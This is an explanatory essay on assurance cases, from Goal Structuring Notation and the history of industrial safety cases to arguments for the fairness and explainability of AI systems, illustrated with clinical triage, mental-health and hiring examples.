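# Ethical Assurance of AI Systems: Assurance Cases for Fairness and Explainability

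## What an assurance case is and where it comes from

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context of use. Engineers write them for aircraft, reactors, oil platforms and railways, usually because a regulator or customer wants that claim justified before the system goes into service. If the property is safety, they call it a safety case. Since about 2020, researchers, most of them in Britain, have used the same form of argument for ethical goals such as the fairness or explainability of an AI system. This is called ethical assurance, and its parts come nearly unchanged from safety engineering.

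An assurance case is part of the wider activity of assurance. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) use the word to mean providing justified confidence in some property of interest. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) add that one party argues from the available evidence to give another party warrant for believing a claim about the system. For example, a team may be sure of its braking system, but it has no assurance case until it sets out grounds that an outsider can inspect.

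Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, did much to give the method its present shape. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) calls for "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. He says "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, and "in a particular context" because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly. To illustrate the second point, he invites the reader to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe. The "system" may be a network of pipes or a set of operating procedures. Kelly found that the argument was the part most often missing, and he remarks that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case. Authors would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident)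 without explaining how these bore on safety.

### The parts of a case

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for making the argument in an assurance case explicit. Researchers at York devised it in the early 1990s, and Kelly extended it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference work for GSN users, defines six core elements.

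| Element | Symbol | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | System X can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way in which the authors divide a claim into smaller claims | Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Definitions, scope, or a pointer to a description of the system | All identified system hazards |
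| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or a strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |

In GSN, a "goal" is a claim, which can be true or false, and a "solution" is a piece of evidence. In ethical assurance, the top claim is called the goal claim, and the more specific claims beneath it are called property claims.

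In GSN, arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run sideways to context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. A context or an assumption applies to the whole branch below the point where it is attached, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. Strategies explain the reasoning but are not part of the support, so deleting all of them from the diagram should still leave a complete chain of claims. The working group also insists that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

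The notation is optional. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case*, part of the guidance for its Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) tool, describes a simpler form, inspired by GSN, that should be easier for people outside engineering to use. The main alternative to GSN, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), comes from the consultancy Adelard and puts more weight on the written justification for each step.

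GSN's idea of an argument owes a great deal to Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who wrote in the 1950s about how people reason outside mathematics. Toulmin distinguished six parts of an argument, illustrated here with a slightly extended example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group. The data is that a car is travelling at 80 miles an hour, and the claim is that its driver is breaking the speed limit. The warrant, which justifies moving from the data to the claim, is the rule that nobody may drive faster than 70 on a British public road. The backing for the warrant is traffic law. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks how firmly the claim follows. The rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would not follow, for instance that the car is on a private road.

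Most of this has a counterpart in GSN. Goals are claims, and solutions point to data. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, equates the strategy with the warrant. A justification serves roughly as backing. The six core elements have no equivalent of the qualifier or the rebuttal. The working group added a way to draw challenges to an argument only in the third version of its standard, in May 2021.

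Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. In classical logic, one can check the reasoning without knowing anything about the subject, because anyone who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, has to accept B. Toulmin gave up this separation between reasoning and subject matter because he had in mind disputes over topics like aesthetics and ethics, where the parties may not agree on the premises. Rushby's objection has some merit for a fuel valve, but Toulmin's approach seems better suited to fairness, where people usually disagree about the premises.

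### Kelly's six steps and an aircraft example

In his doctoral thesis of 1998 Kelly set out a procedure for building a case from the top down:

1. Identify the claim to support.
2. State the basis of the claim: which system, in which setting, with which definitions.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. State the basis of the strategy, including any assumptions and the reasons for choosing it.
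5. Carry out the strategy. This produces smaller claims, and each of them goes back to step 1.
6. Where a claim is basic enough to need no further division, cite the evidence and stop.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives a partial assurance case for the software that controls the fuel supply of an aircraft engine. The goal claim is that the fuel control software is acceptably safe to operate within the engine system. Its context describes the software, the engine system and the operating conditions. The group leaves "acceptably safe" undefined at this level because, it argues, the rest of the argument supplies the meaning. A reviewer could already ask which release of the software the description covers, or object that the operating conditions are too narrow for the claim to be useful, as in the group's example of a system that is safe on Tuesdays.

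The next step restates the claim in a workable form, that the software's contribution to engine hazards is acceptable, and records the assumption that all system hazards have been correctly identified. A reviewer should examine this assumption carefully, because an assumption in GSN has no support by definition. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, the engine could still fail even if every statement further down is true. The reviewer can demand that the assumption be turned into a claim and supported with evidence.

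The strategy is to argue about each hazard in turn that the software may contribute to. The context for the strategy lists two: fuel starvation, in which fuel fails to reach the engine, and fuel exhaustion, in which no fuel is left. The obvious challenge is whether the list is complete and, for example, why it leaves out fire.

The strategy produces one property claim for each hazard, which the authors then divide further. The software could contribute to fuel starvation through its management of fuel distribution, the pumps or the cut-off valve, and to fuel exhaustion through its monitoring of the fuel or its control of fuel jettison. For each of these five contributions, there is a claim that it is "acceptably managed". Another claim states that the possible contributions to each hazard have been identified completely and correctly, so the authors have to argue for completeness at this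 level, whereas they only assumed it higher up. A reviewer could question the word "acceptably" and ask for the measurable requirement behind it.

The published example stops there, short of any evidence. To finish the branch for the cut-off valve, suppose that the team claims that no single software fault can close the valve in flight, and cites a fault tree; and that it claims that the valve responded correctly to every command in testing, and cites a test report. The working group's list of weaknesses gives a reviewer plenty to try:

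- The test report may concern an earlier release of the software, so that its relevance is in doubt.
- The fault tree and the tests may both rest on the same mistaken model of the valve, in which case they are not two independent supports.
- Records showing that the programmers followed a good process would bear on the claim only indirectly.
- The results may only just meet the requirement. The group adds a wrinkle here: a bare pass on pessimistic figures can persuade more than a comfortable pass on optimistic ones.

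The reviewer should also open the documents, to see that they exist and that they contain what the authors attribute to them.

Authors often skip the middle of such a chain. In another of the group's examples, an industrial press is claimed to be acceptably safe because a cage surrounds its motor and drive belts. The reader cannot see why the cage makes the press safe until the authors add the missing claim that the machinery might trap an operator's hands and that the cage deals with this hazard. Authors may also find that their evidence does not cover the lowest claim. If they can find no more evidence, they have to weaken that claim and every claim that depends on it, so the goal claim may end up more modest than the one they started with.

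The fuel example fills in a template that has blanks for the software, the system, the hazards and the software's contributions to them. The group begins to fill in the same blanks for the software that controls an aircraft's brakes, where the hazards are leaving the runway, overrunning it, and fire from overheated brakes. A reusable template of this kind is called an argument pattern, and it lists the kinds of claim that a case for a given goal should contain. York's researchers added patterns to GSN in 1997, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a record from the UK's national assessment of university research. Patterns save work and preserve what earlier authors learned, but Burr and Leslie point out that they transfer poorly between fields. A pattern for software security in finance will differ a good deal from one for the safety of medical devices, so an author has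 to check that the template suits the case.

### Good reasons that new facts can overturn

An assurance case cannot prove its claim, because nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size or know everything about the conditions in which a system will run. Goodenough and colleagues, quoted by Porter and colleagues, write that "an assurance case provides defeasible reasons for believing that a claim is true". A defeasible reason is a good reason that a new fact can overturn.

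New facts can do this in two ways. A pilot's incident report showing the cut-off valve closing by itself in flight would rebut the claim directly, because it is evidence for the opposite. Suppose instead that the test rig turns out to have held a different model of valve. The software did pass its tests, but that result no longer supports the conclusion. Logicians call this undercutting, and the private road undercuts the inference about the speeding driver in the same way. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises reviewers to use some judgement when undercutting, because in theory one can always think of another circumstance that would break the inference, and a reviewer who insists on ruling out every one is asking for a proof that engineers cannot supply.

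Rushby proposes that every step from claims to a higher claim should be strictly deductive, so that uncertainty remains only in the step from evidence to the lowest claims. Reviewers would then know exactly what to check at each step. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice. Finding reasons to doubt a case, called defeaters, and quantifying confidence in it have since become a subject of their own.

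Defeasibility also means that a case can go out of date. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* treats a safety case as a "living argument" that engineers must keep in line with the actual safety of the system. It says that many existing cases leave their context and assumptions unstated, so nobody can tell which claims a design change affects. Burr and Leslie see an advantage in defeasibility, because if any informed person may raise a fact that casts doubt on the argument, there is a reason to include affected people in the discussion.

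### How safety cases spread

Older safety laws prescribed what to build. In 1862, the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery in England broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Legislation then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Rules, inspection and better engineering did a lot of good. Rushby cites figures showing that British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, even though boiler pressures were rising. However, such rules are written in response to hazards that have already killed people.

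After the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, engineers in the UK nuclear industry began to write safety cases for the design of plants, and legislation made this compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American type of reactor with more computer-based functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals.

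Meanwhile the idea was entering general law. A government committee under Lord Robens concluded in 1972 that people who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974, the same year an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community required operators of hazardous plants to submit safety reports.

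The offshore oil industry was slower to adopt safety cases. It still relied on an older system of permits for individual jobs in 1988, when an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases in 1990, and regulations followed in 1992. Kelly observes that before both Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail disaster, designers and operators had some knowledge of safety and had standards, but had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change, though a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes the industry made after Piper Alpha.

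Railways came under safety case regulations in 1994. In 1995, Kelly and two colleagues reported that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument, which was often convincing. York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to address this problem, and aerospace adopted it early. In 2003, Kelly listed its uses as including Eurofighter avionics, the Hawk aircraft, Rolls-Royce Trent engine control systems, British military air traffic management and Swedish air traffic control. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), for the military jet, explains the notation and includes a symbol for any goal that still "lacks credible supporting argument or evidence". In 2006, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority issued guidance on safety cases for aerodromes and air traffic services.

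Civil aviation never fully switched to assurance cases. DO-178C, the 2011 revision of the guideline for software on commercial airliners, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. It mentions an assurance case only as one technique for justifying a method outside the guideline.

### A case compared with a checklist

Under a prescriptive code, an operator claims safety by satisfying the regulator's requirements. With a safety case, the operator must explain why the system is safe and choose the evidence, and the regulator judges the argument. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws this contrast for AI in *Argument-based assurance cases*, an annexe to its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The annexe describes the older approach as one-size-fits-all standards, with governance often reduced to a check-box exercise after the fact. An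 assurance case should instead begin at the start of the project.

Kelly gives an example of the problems caused by starting a safety case late. The designers of a plant at Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England, drew up a firm proposal before giving it to the safety department, which found hazards too serious for a convincing safety case. They redesigned the plant by the same process and ran into different problems. They didn't arrive at a design they could argue was safe until the third redesign, when they made the safety case part of the design requirements.

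A checklist also involves reasoning. Rushby notes that the committee behind an airworthiness guideline must have had some argument for thinking its objectives sufficient, but did not publish it. This makes it harder for developers to justify a new technique. DO-178B, the guideline's previous version, let them use alternative methods if they could give a rationale, but it gave no rationale for its own methods that they could use for comparison.

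However, guidelines have an advantage over custom-made cases because many experts debate them and long experience tests them. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to software that failed to meet its requirements, as opposed to requirements that were themselves wrong. A custom-made case may be read only by its authors and a regulator, who are all prone to look for confirmation, and safety cases have missed fatal faults. Rushby prefers a mixture, in which authors adapt templates that a whole professional community has scrutinised.

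That advice is harder to follow for ethical goals. Fairness has no trusted standard like DO-178C, backed by decades of flights. This makes an explicit argument more attractive, but it also means there is no comparable record against which to test a fairness template.

### The turn to ethical goals

- 2020: the ICO guidance, with its annexe on assurance cases.
- October 2021: Burr and Leslie, *Ethical Assurance*.
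- March 2022: Porter and colleagues, the PRAISE argument pattern.
- Since then: the TEA method and open-source tool, from the Alan Turing Institute with the University of York.

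## Turning an ethical principle into a claim that can be argued

A team that wants to show that its system is fair must first establish what would count as fair, because people can agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it is fair. A team arguing that an aircraft engine's fuel software is safe can skip this step. Everyone agrees that the engine should keep running in flight, so the team can start with whether the software might stop it.

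Much of the method for arguing safety also applies to ethics. The team still states its claims openly, limits them to a context of use and ties each one to evidence that a reviewer can trace. It also has to maintain the case for as long as the system runs. Kelly described a safety argument as growing through preliminary, interim and operational stages. Burr and Leslie link the last stage back to the first to make a cycle, because society changes as well as software. If spending habits or language shift, a model's training data slowly stops representing the population, and a fairness case can go out of date even if the code stays the same.

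### "Acceptably safe" and "acceptably fair"

In *The SAFE-D Principles*, the Alan Turing Institute warns that the word "fairness" can be confusing because people use it to mean non-discrimination, equitable outcomes, fair procedure and wider ideas of social justice. A fairness claim differs from a safety claim in every part.

| Part of the claim | "Acceptably safe" | "Acceptably fair" |
|---|---|---|
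| The property | Mainly freedom from death, injury and damage | Several meanings, which can conflict |
| What could go wrong | Hazards that engineers find by established methods | No agreed list; it depends on who is affected and on past discrimination |
| "Acceptably" | Often, risk as low as reasonably practicable | No accepted threshold; the team has to propose and defend one |
| Context | Operating conditions and users | The same, plus the local population, its history and the law |
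| What settles a dispute | Usually more tests or better data | Sometimes nothing in the data, because the parties differ over values |

The row on "acceptably" is the most difficult. In safety, one standard is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A developer of driverless cars can report how far its vehicles have travelled without injuring anyone and argue that the cost of reducing risk further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Industry norms help settle what is practicable. Burr and Leslie leave open whether this approach will transfer to ethics. One obstacle is that under ALARP, less risk is better and cost is the main reason to stop reducing it. With fairness, a change that helps one group may leave another worse off, so someone would still have to decide whose errors to reduce, even if the standard were "as fair as reasonably practicable".

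Safety also involves value judgements. Burr and Leslie mention a power station that runs safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings. They concede that pollution could count as a safety matter, but engineers tend to define safety by the priorities and standards of their own field. Safety engineers have mostly settled such questions through decades of regulation and practice, whereas a team working on fairness has to settle them within the project.

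### From principle to evidence

SAFE-D stands for sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data. Sustainability covers a system's safety and reliability, including harms that appear long after the project ends. Accountability requires traceable records and a person who answers for the outcome. Explainability means giving people an accessible account of a system and its decisions. The data principle covers quality, integrity and lawful handling. The Institute also produced a version for criminal justice with staff of the UK's Ministry of Justice. In the Ministry's *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025), fairness includes balancing the interests of victims, defendants, prisoners, families and staff.

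Because a principle is too broad to argue for directly, the Institute divides each one into core attributes. The attributes of fairness are bias mitigation, diversity and inclusiveness, non-discrimination, and equality. The attributes of explainability are interpretability, responsible choice of model, accessible reasons for decisions, and training for the system's operators.

These lists are not fixed. The Institute puts reproducibility under accountability, while the Ministry puts it under explainability. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes a fairness pattern for which the project team, working with stakeholders, replaced diversity and equality with non-exclusion and equitable impact. The Institute calls its attributes a "reflect-list" and lets a team set aside any that it can justify treating as irrelevant.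 A reviewer should ask to see the justification, because dropping an attribute is an easy way to avoid an awkward claim.

The Ministry of Justice sets out five steps for putting the principles into practice. A team identifies the principles that apply, weighs their importance, specifies them using the attributes, revises the result with stakeholders, and implements it. The order is slightly odd, because a team can hardly weigh fairness against explainability before deciding what each requires, but the team can revisit the weighting during the revision step.

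Burr and Leslie describe the work as a cycle of reflecting, acting and justifying. The team reflects on its goals and the properties that would achieve them, acts to establish those properties, and then gathers the evidence of what it did. It examines the whole life of the project, not only the finished model.

| Phase | Stages in Burr and Leslie's model | A fairness question that arises there |
|---|---|---|
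| Project design | Project planning; problem formulation; data extraction or procurement; data analysis | Is being taken into care within six months of a social worker's visit a good proxy for a child being "at risk"? |
| Model development | Preprocessing and feature engineering; model selection; training; validation and testing; reporting | Should a clinical model leave out indicators of deprivation? |
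| System deployment | Putting the model into a working system; user training; use and monitoring; updating or withdrawal | Do staff trust the model's output too much, or ignore it? |

That makes thirteen stages, the same number as in the Ministry of Justice's *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework (text only)* (2025). The Alan Turing Institute's *What is the Project Lifecycle?*, a teaching text, has twelve. The difference matters little because the Institute offers the model as a heuristic and expects real projects to move back and forth between stages. The question about children at risk shows why the early stages belong in the model. If a team used removal by the authorities as a poor proxy for risk, it could train a model that predicted removals accurately, and no later test against the same proxy would reveal the mistake.

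Burr and Leslie's running example is a hypothetical tool that sorts incoming hospital patients by risk of deterioration and advises the clinician. Suppose the team has chosen fairness as its principle and bias mitigation as an attribute. The team is worried about diagnostic access bias, which arises when some people have less access to health care than others, so records misrepresent how common an illness is among them. It asks a panel of clinical experts and social care workers who know the site to examine the data. Its property claim is that it consulted this panel and minimised the effect of bias.

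Burr and Leslie point out that this claim cannot support the goal claim on its own. It also joins two statements that need different evidence, so a careful author would split it in two. Meeting minutes can show that the team consulted a panel, but only an analysis of the data can show what happened to the bias.

The team must also state why its evidence supports the claim. It might adjust the model to satisfy a statistical fairness constraint and cite test results showing that the model meets it. A reader may still doubt that the constraint amounts to fairness. In Burr and Leslie's example, the team answers that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint after deliberating together. The ethical argument now depends on this answer, so a reviewer would want to know who was in the group and whether anyone dissented.

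### One claim specified badly, then well

The training course in the TEA Platform's *Your First Sip of TEA* begins with a vendor that calls its software for screening job applications "fair and non-discriminatory". In their hospital example, Burr and Leslie use a similar statement, "This decision support tool is fair." Nobody can argue for or against such a statement until whoever makes it says which notion of fairness they mean.

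Their improved version is about the use of the tool by healthcare professionals "in a formal healthcare setting", and the claim is that this use "can help advance" health equity. The reader now knows who will use the tool and where, and the authors can attach a definition of health equity. But the new claim is still very hard to refute, because almost anything can help, and it leaves out both the patients under comparison and anyone's duties towards them. A fuller version might read:

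> When triage nurses at Hospital H use version 3 of the tool to sort adult emergency patients, then among patients who will deteriorate, the tool is no more likely to miss those from the city's most deprived districts than those from elsewhere. The nurse can see the reasons for each score and overrule it. The hospital checks these points every three months and suspends the tool if any no longer holds.

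A critic can test this claim because it specifies the users, the setting, the version, the groups and the error that matters. It also gives the hospital a duty to act. A statistician would still ask how large a difference the hospital would attribute to chance.

The precise wording also exposes limits that "the tool is fair" hid. The claim covers missed patients but not false alarms, and deprivation but not ethnicity or disability. It also leaves out people who never reach the hospital. Diagnostic access bias may be a problem here too. If doctors have tended to overlook deterioration among poorer patients, the records will understate how many of them the tool misses.

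A specification that suits one setting may be wrong for another. Burr and Leslie observe that explainability would require something very different for patients who lack the capacity to make decisions than for consenting adults in cancer treatment. After working through these questions, the team may also abandon the project because they find that the tool's purpose is unclear or that its risks outweigh its benefits.

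### What a case should cover, and who should decide

The Alan Turing Institute names a case after its goal, so a team writes a "fairness case" as it would a safety case. Porter and colleagues object that most assurance tools treat values separately and leave open how to reconcile them. Their PRAISE pattern aims for a single argument that using the system is ethically acceptable overall.

For example, the hospital tool's team wants to publish how well its data represent small groups of patients, but detailed breakdowns may reveal who those patients are. Separate cases for fairness and privacy could each look sound even if nobody had argued that the balance between them was right. However, a claim about one property is easier to state precisely and to check. Burr and Leslie's approach would let the team place explainability beneath fairness, on the grounds that patients need explanations to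 give informed consent, or fairness beneath explainability. The team could also treat them as joint goals that share lower claims, or write two cases.

Researchers also disagree about who should set the structure of the argument. Porter and colleagues distinguish a top-down approach, in which researchers specify the structure, from a bottom-up approach, in which directly affected people help to design it. They provide a detailed template and expect affected people to help fill it in and, if necessary, revise it. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) give the task to an independent ethics board with members from several stakeholder groups, which interprets the principles, extracts requirements for each step of the lifecycle and sets criteria for balancing them.

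Burr and Leslie think a pattern is more legitimate if it emerges from existing cases that converge on the same structure, or from deliberation among stakeholders. Convergence alone is weak support, because authors who copy one another also converge. Deliberation gives stronger support, at least when the question is which harms matter. It is less clearly suited to establishing whether a dataset is adequate, so Porter and colleagues' mixture seems sensible.

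Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, start instead from user requirements, by which they mean the specific ethical concerns of a system's users. To derive them, they adapt System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method with which safety engineers trace how a system could pass from a safe state into a hazard and then into a loss. For the principle of transparency they list eight losses and eleven hazards. One hazard is that the system gives a wrong explanation of its output. They work through it as follows:

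1. Look for causes, such as an unsuitable explanation method or wrong parameters.
2. State a constraint: the system must not give a wrong explanation.
3. Recommend a design: the system should provide the faithfulness of its explanations, that is, how far they reflect what actually produced the output.
4. Turn this into a requirement that someone can verify, in this instance by an algorithmic evaluation.

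The supplier answers a series of questions based on such requirements and provides evidence. An ethics validator comments on each answer until satisfied, and the question then turns from red to green on the screen. A regulator can still send the answers back.

This comes closer than the other proposals to giving ethics a hazard list. But eight of the eleven hazards are the absence of something, such as a document, an explanation or an evaluation, so a supplier can remove most of them by producing the missing item, whatever its quality. Another problem is that Zhou and Chen define AI users as those who rely on the system to inform their decisions. In their case study, a system that shortlists job applicants, the users are the recruiters. The applicants have more at stake, yet they fit only under "visitors/general public", a group that Zhou and Chen say their model of stakeholders' dependencies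 can leave out. The requirements include freedom from gender bias, but nothing in the procedure would lead recruiters to ask applicants what else they consider unfair.

### Whether principles are a sound starting point

Luke Munn, a media researcher, rejects the starting point these methods share. In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), he argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, because they are contested or too incoherent to apply; isolated, because the industry and the education system around them largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. Figures that Zhou and Chen cite from earlier surveys support the first charge: 75% of ethical frameworks contain only general principles with very little detail, and more than 80% offer little or no information on practical application.

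Burr and Leslie had already replied to the complaint about vagueness in 2021. They argue that principles are meant to provide reasons, which other reasons can outweigh, rather than to determine an action by themselves, and that people have to specify them for each setting. Respecting autonomy requires different things of a chatbot that teaches children and one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders. The rewritten hospital claim supports this reply, since a vague principle led to a statement that evidence could refute, but people can still disagree over which specification to choose.

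Burr and Leslie agree with much of the diagnosis about isolation. They regard documentation tools such as model cards, which are short reports on a model's performance and intended use, as "nowhere near enough" unless organisations also change their habits. Their lifecycle model should help by bringing ethical questions into ordinary project work. But they also say that such reflection flourishes only in organisations that build a culture for it, so their method partly depends on the culture that Munn finds missing.

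Their weakest reply is to the charge of toothlessness. They say an open argument lets critics see its gaps and use them to press for improvements or legal action. They also suggest that regulators could require the activities that generate evidence. Both replies depend on someone outside the project having access to the case and the power to act on it, and the method provides neither. The Ministry of Justice tells its staff that the SAFE-D principles guide choices "but do not restrict or limit them", which is close to Munn's complaint. Munn's suggestions include closer attention to accuracy and auditing, and a well-specified assurance case could serve that purpose if an auditor had the authority to reject it.

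Another worry is that Goal Structuring Notation makes technical and ethical claims look alike. The claim that a valve responds to commands goes in the same kind of rectangle as the claim that a definition of fairness is legitimate, with the same kind of arrow leading to its support. A reader may think that engineers have established both in the same way. The team may come to think so too, and treat a patient group's objection as a gap that another document can close.

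Burr and Leslie insist that a team should not present its argument to stakeholders as fact, because they may legitimately challenge the goal or the weight the team gives it. Porter and colleagues similarly say that their template should support human judgement and that nobody should work through it mechanically. But a reader who sees only the finished diagram will not know of these intentions. Teams could use the diagram itself to mark the claims that rest on a choice of values, record who made the choice, and show unresolved objections with the newer notation for challenges. Moral disagreements might then even be easier to find in the diagram than in a long report.

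### Models without a fixed context

Every method described so far requires a team to state where and how people will use the system. Zhou and Chen, for instance, tie their main claim to a specified operating environment and require the data used to evaluate explanations to resemble the system's actual inputs. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot meet this requirement in advance. One customer may use the model to tutor children and another to screen job applications, and the developer may not know about either use.

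In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why this undermines the traditional safety case. Engineers specify an aircraft component and then check that it meets the specification, whereas developers of generative models discover many of a model's capabilities after training. The model's behaviour also varies with the wording of a prompt, further training and the software others build around it. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, leaving the company with a safety case for a system that no longer exists.

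Lee and colleagues write about safety, but the lack of a context is a bigger problem for fairness. Some dangerous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack, are a concern in almost any use, but a fairness claim depends on the particular use to determine which groups to compare and what good or burden the system distributes among them. Without a particular use, evaluators can report a language model's results on tests that somebody chose, but they can't say whether the model is fair.

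One solution is to make the claim about a specific application. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to a government system that helps to evaluate tenders, where a team can identify the bidders, the officials who use the output and the rules that bind them. They also describe comparative arguments, in which a team claims that its system is no worse than an existing one. These arguments need no absolute threshold, but Lee and colleagues warn that the existing system, human or automated, has often never been formally certified. This is a serious problem for fairness because a hiring tool could pass by matching a prejudiced interview panel. The comparison is still useful to an employer if the panel is the only alternative, provided that nobody reports the result as "fair".

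Applications also need a way to handle changes in the underlying model. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements and revising the case when the model or its use changes. Burr and Leslie had earlier suggested dividing a case into modules, with contracts that make each organisation legally answerable for the claims in its part, though they noted that modular cases were an open research problem even in safety. For a hospital that builds its triage tool on a purchased model, the most useful term in such a contract might be a requirement that the supplier give notice before changing the model, so that the hospital can repeat its tests.

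## How the case for fairness is built, with a clinical example

Once a team has defined fairness, it has to decide which supporting claims the case needs. *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022) sets out an argument pattern for digital mental health technologies, such as therapy apps, which was mentioned earlier. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* explains the reasoning behind the pattern.

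The pattern rests on two kinds of duty. A negative duty forbids developers from exposing a group to more than its share of harm, for example by discriminating against it. The Institute regards this as a minimum, since a service could satisfy it while benefiting nobody. A positive duty requires developers to bring about good outcomes, sometimes giving priority to the worst off. British law already combines the two by requiring public authorities to eliminate unlawful discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

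### Four arguments and a place for stakeholders

The goal claim concerns how the technology distributes harms and benefits, and four arguments support it.

Under bias mitigation, the team shows how it identified, evaluated and reduced biases during the project. There are too many biases for a template to list, so the Institute asks for a method open enough for stakeholders to judge whether the team has dealt with the biases that concern them.

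Non-exclusion is about people who cannot use the technology or have to use an inferior one. Accessible screen design may be enough, but in a public health service the team should also consider whether a good app for some patients would leave the rest with a worse alternative.

The non-discrimination argument covers the groups that the UK's Equality Act 2010 protects. If the team uses a fairness metric, a statistic that compares a model's outputs or errors between groups, it has to explain why it chose that metric. The Institute also wants teams to look beyond the Act to disadvantages in housing, employment and social support, which can worsen mental illness.

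Equitable impact covers the positive duties. The team argues that the technology respects users' autonomy, gives weight to the most disadvantaged and keeps working. The Institute notes that behavioural nudges can lose their effect over time and that free apps can start charging once they have enough users, so the team has to monitor the technology long after launch to support this argument.

The Alan Turing Institute adds a "stakeholder" element to the usual description of the system and its context of use. This element should include everyone the technology affects, not only its users. In mental health, people largely agree on what a bad outcome is but differ over what recovery means. A team that measured success by return to work would favour users who want to work. Listing the stakeholders beside the goal claim lets a reviewer ask whose idea of a good outcome the team adopted. In the project's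 workshops, the Institute found that every group stressed fairness but the groups understood it differently.

The pattern does not settle conflicts between its ideals. Suppose an update would help homeless users a great deal and everyone else slightly. Someone who prioritises the worst off would favour the update, but someone who wants benefits shared equally could object. The team has to choose and give its reasons. It may also adjust the claims. The Institute accepts, for example, that a claim about autonomy may not be viable for people with severe psychosis.

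In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) apply a similar set of attributes to a research tool that measures heart scar tissue from scans. Their set has diversity and inclusivity in place of non-exclusion. Under bias mitigation, they claim that the tool reduces variation between operators and so limits the effect of clinicians' cognitive biases. They cite a study in which different operators obtained consistent results, as did the same operator on different occasions. This is good evidence about variation, but a tool can be consistently wrong about one group of patients. The team would need to show separately that it measures scars equally well in, say, women and men.

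The other claims have weaker support. Burr and colleagues have no evidence yet that the tool's images help patients take part in decisions, and suggest using surveys and focus groups to gather it. Under equitable impact, they claim that clinicians can easily obtain the software because it is open source. Anyone can confirm that it is available to download, but a small hospital may have nobody who can run it.

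### Starting from examples of unfairness

Hauer, Adler and Zweig (2021), in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, start with situations instead of attributes. They combine assurance cases with acceptance test-driven development, a way of writing software in which customers, developers and testers first agree on examples of how it should behave. Adapted to fairness, it works roughly as follows:

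1. Assemble a group that includes lawyers, data scientists and ethicists as well as the usual participants, and invite members of all the groups that might face discrimination.
2. Collect situations that someone might perceive as unfair.
3. Choose fairness metrics that would detect these situations, and record any situation that no metric can detect.
4. Set thresholds beyond which the group would consider the decisions a problem. Because metrics can conflict, the group has to check that a system could meet all the thresholds together.
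5. Turn the thresholds into tests, automated where possible, and repeat them when the system changes.

The fourth step is hard because the result depends on who is in the test data. If a hiring system makes wrong decisions about 4% of 950 majority applicants and 30% of 50 minority applicants, its overall error rate is 5.3%. On a test set with equal numbers from each group, the rate would be 17%. Hauer and colleagues suggest that a team might set one threshold for the realistic mixture and another for the balanced one. They also describe counterfactual tests, in which the team changes the gender on real applications and checks whether the outcome changes.

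The team then uses the assurance case to explain why passing the tests makes the system "fair enough" for its situation. Some of its claims are about the tests, and others are about whether those tests are still the right ones, such as the claim that nobody has published a new metric the team should consider.

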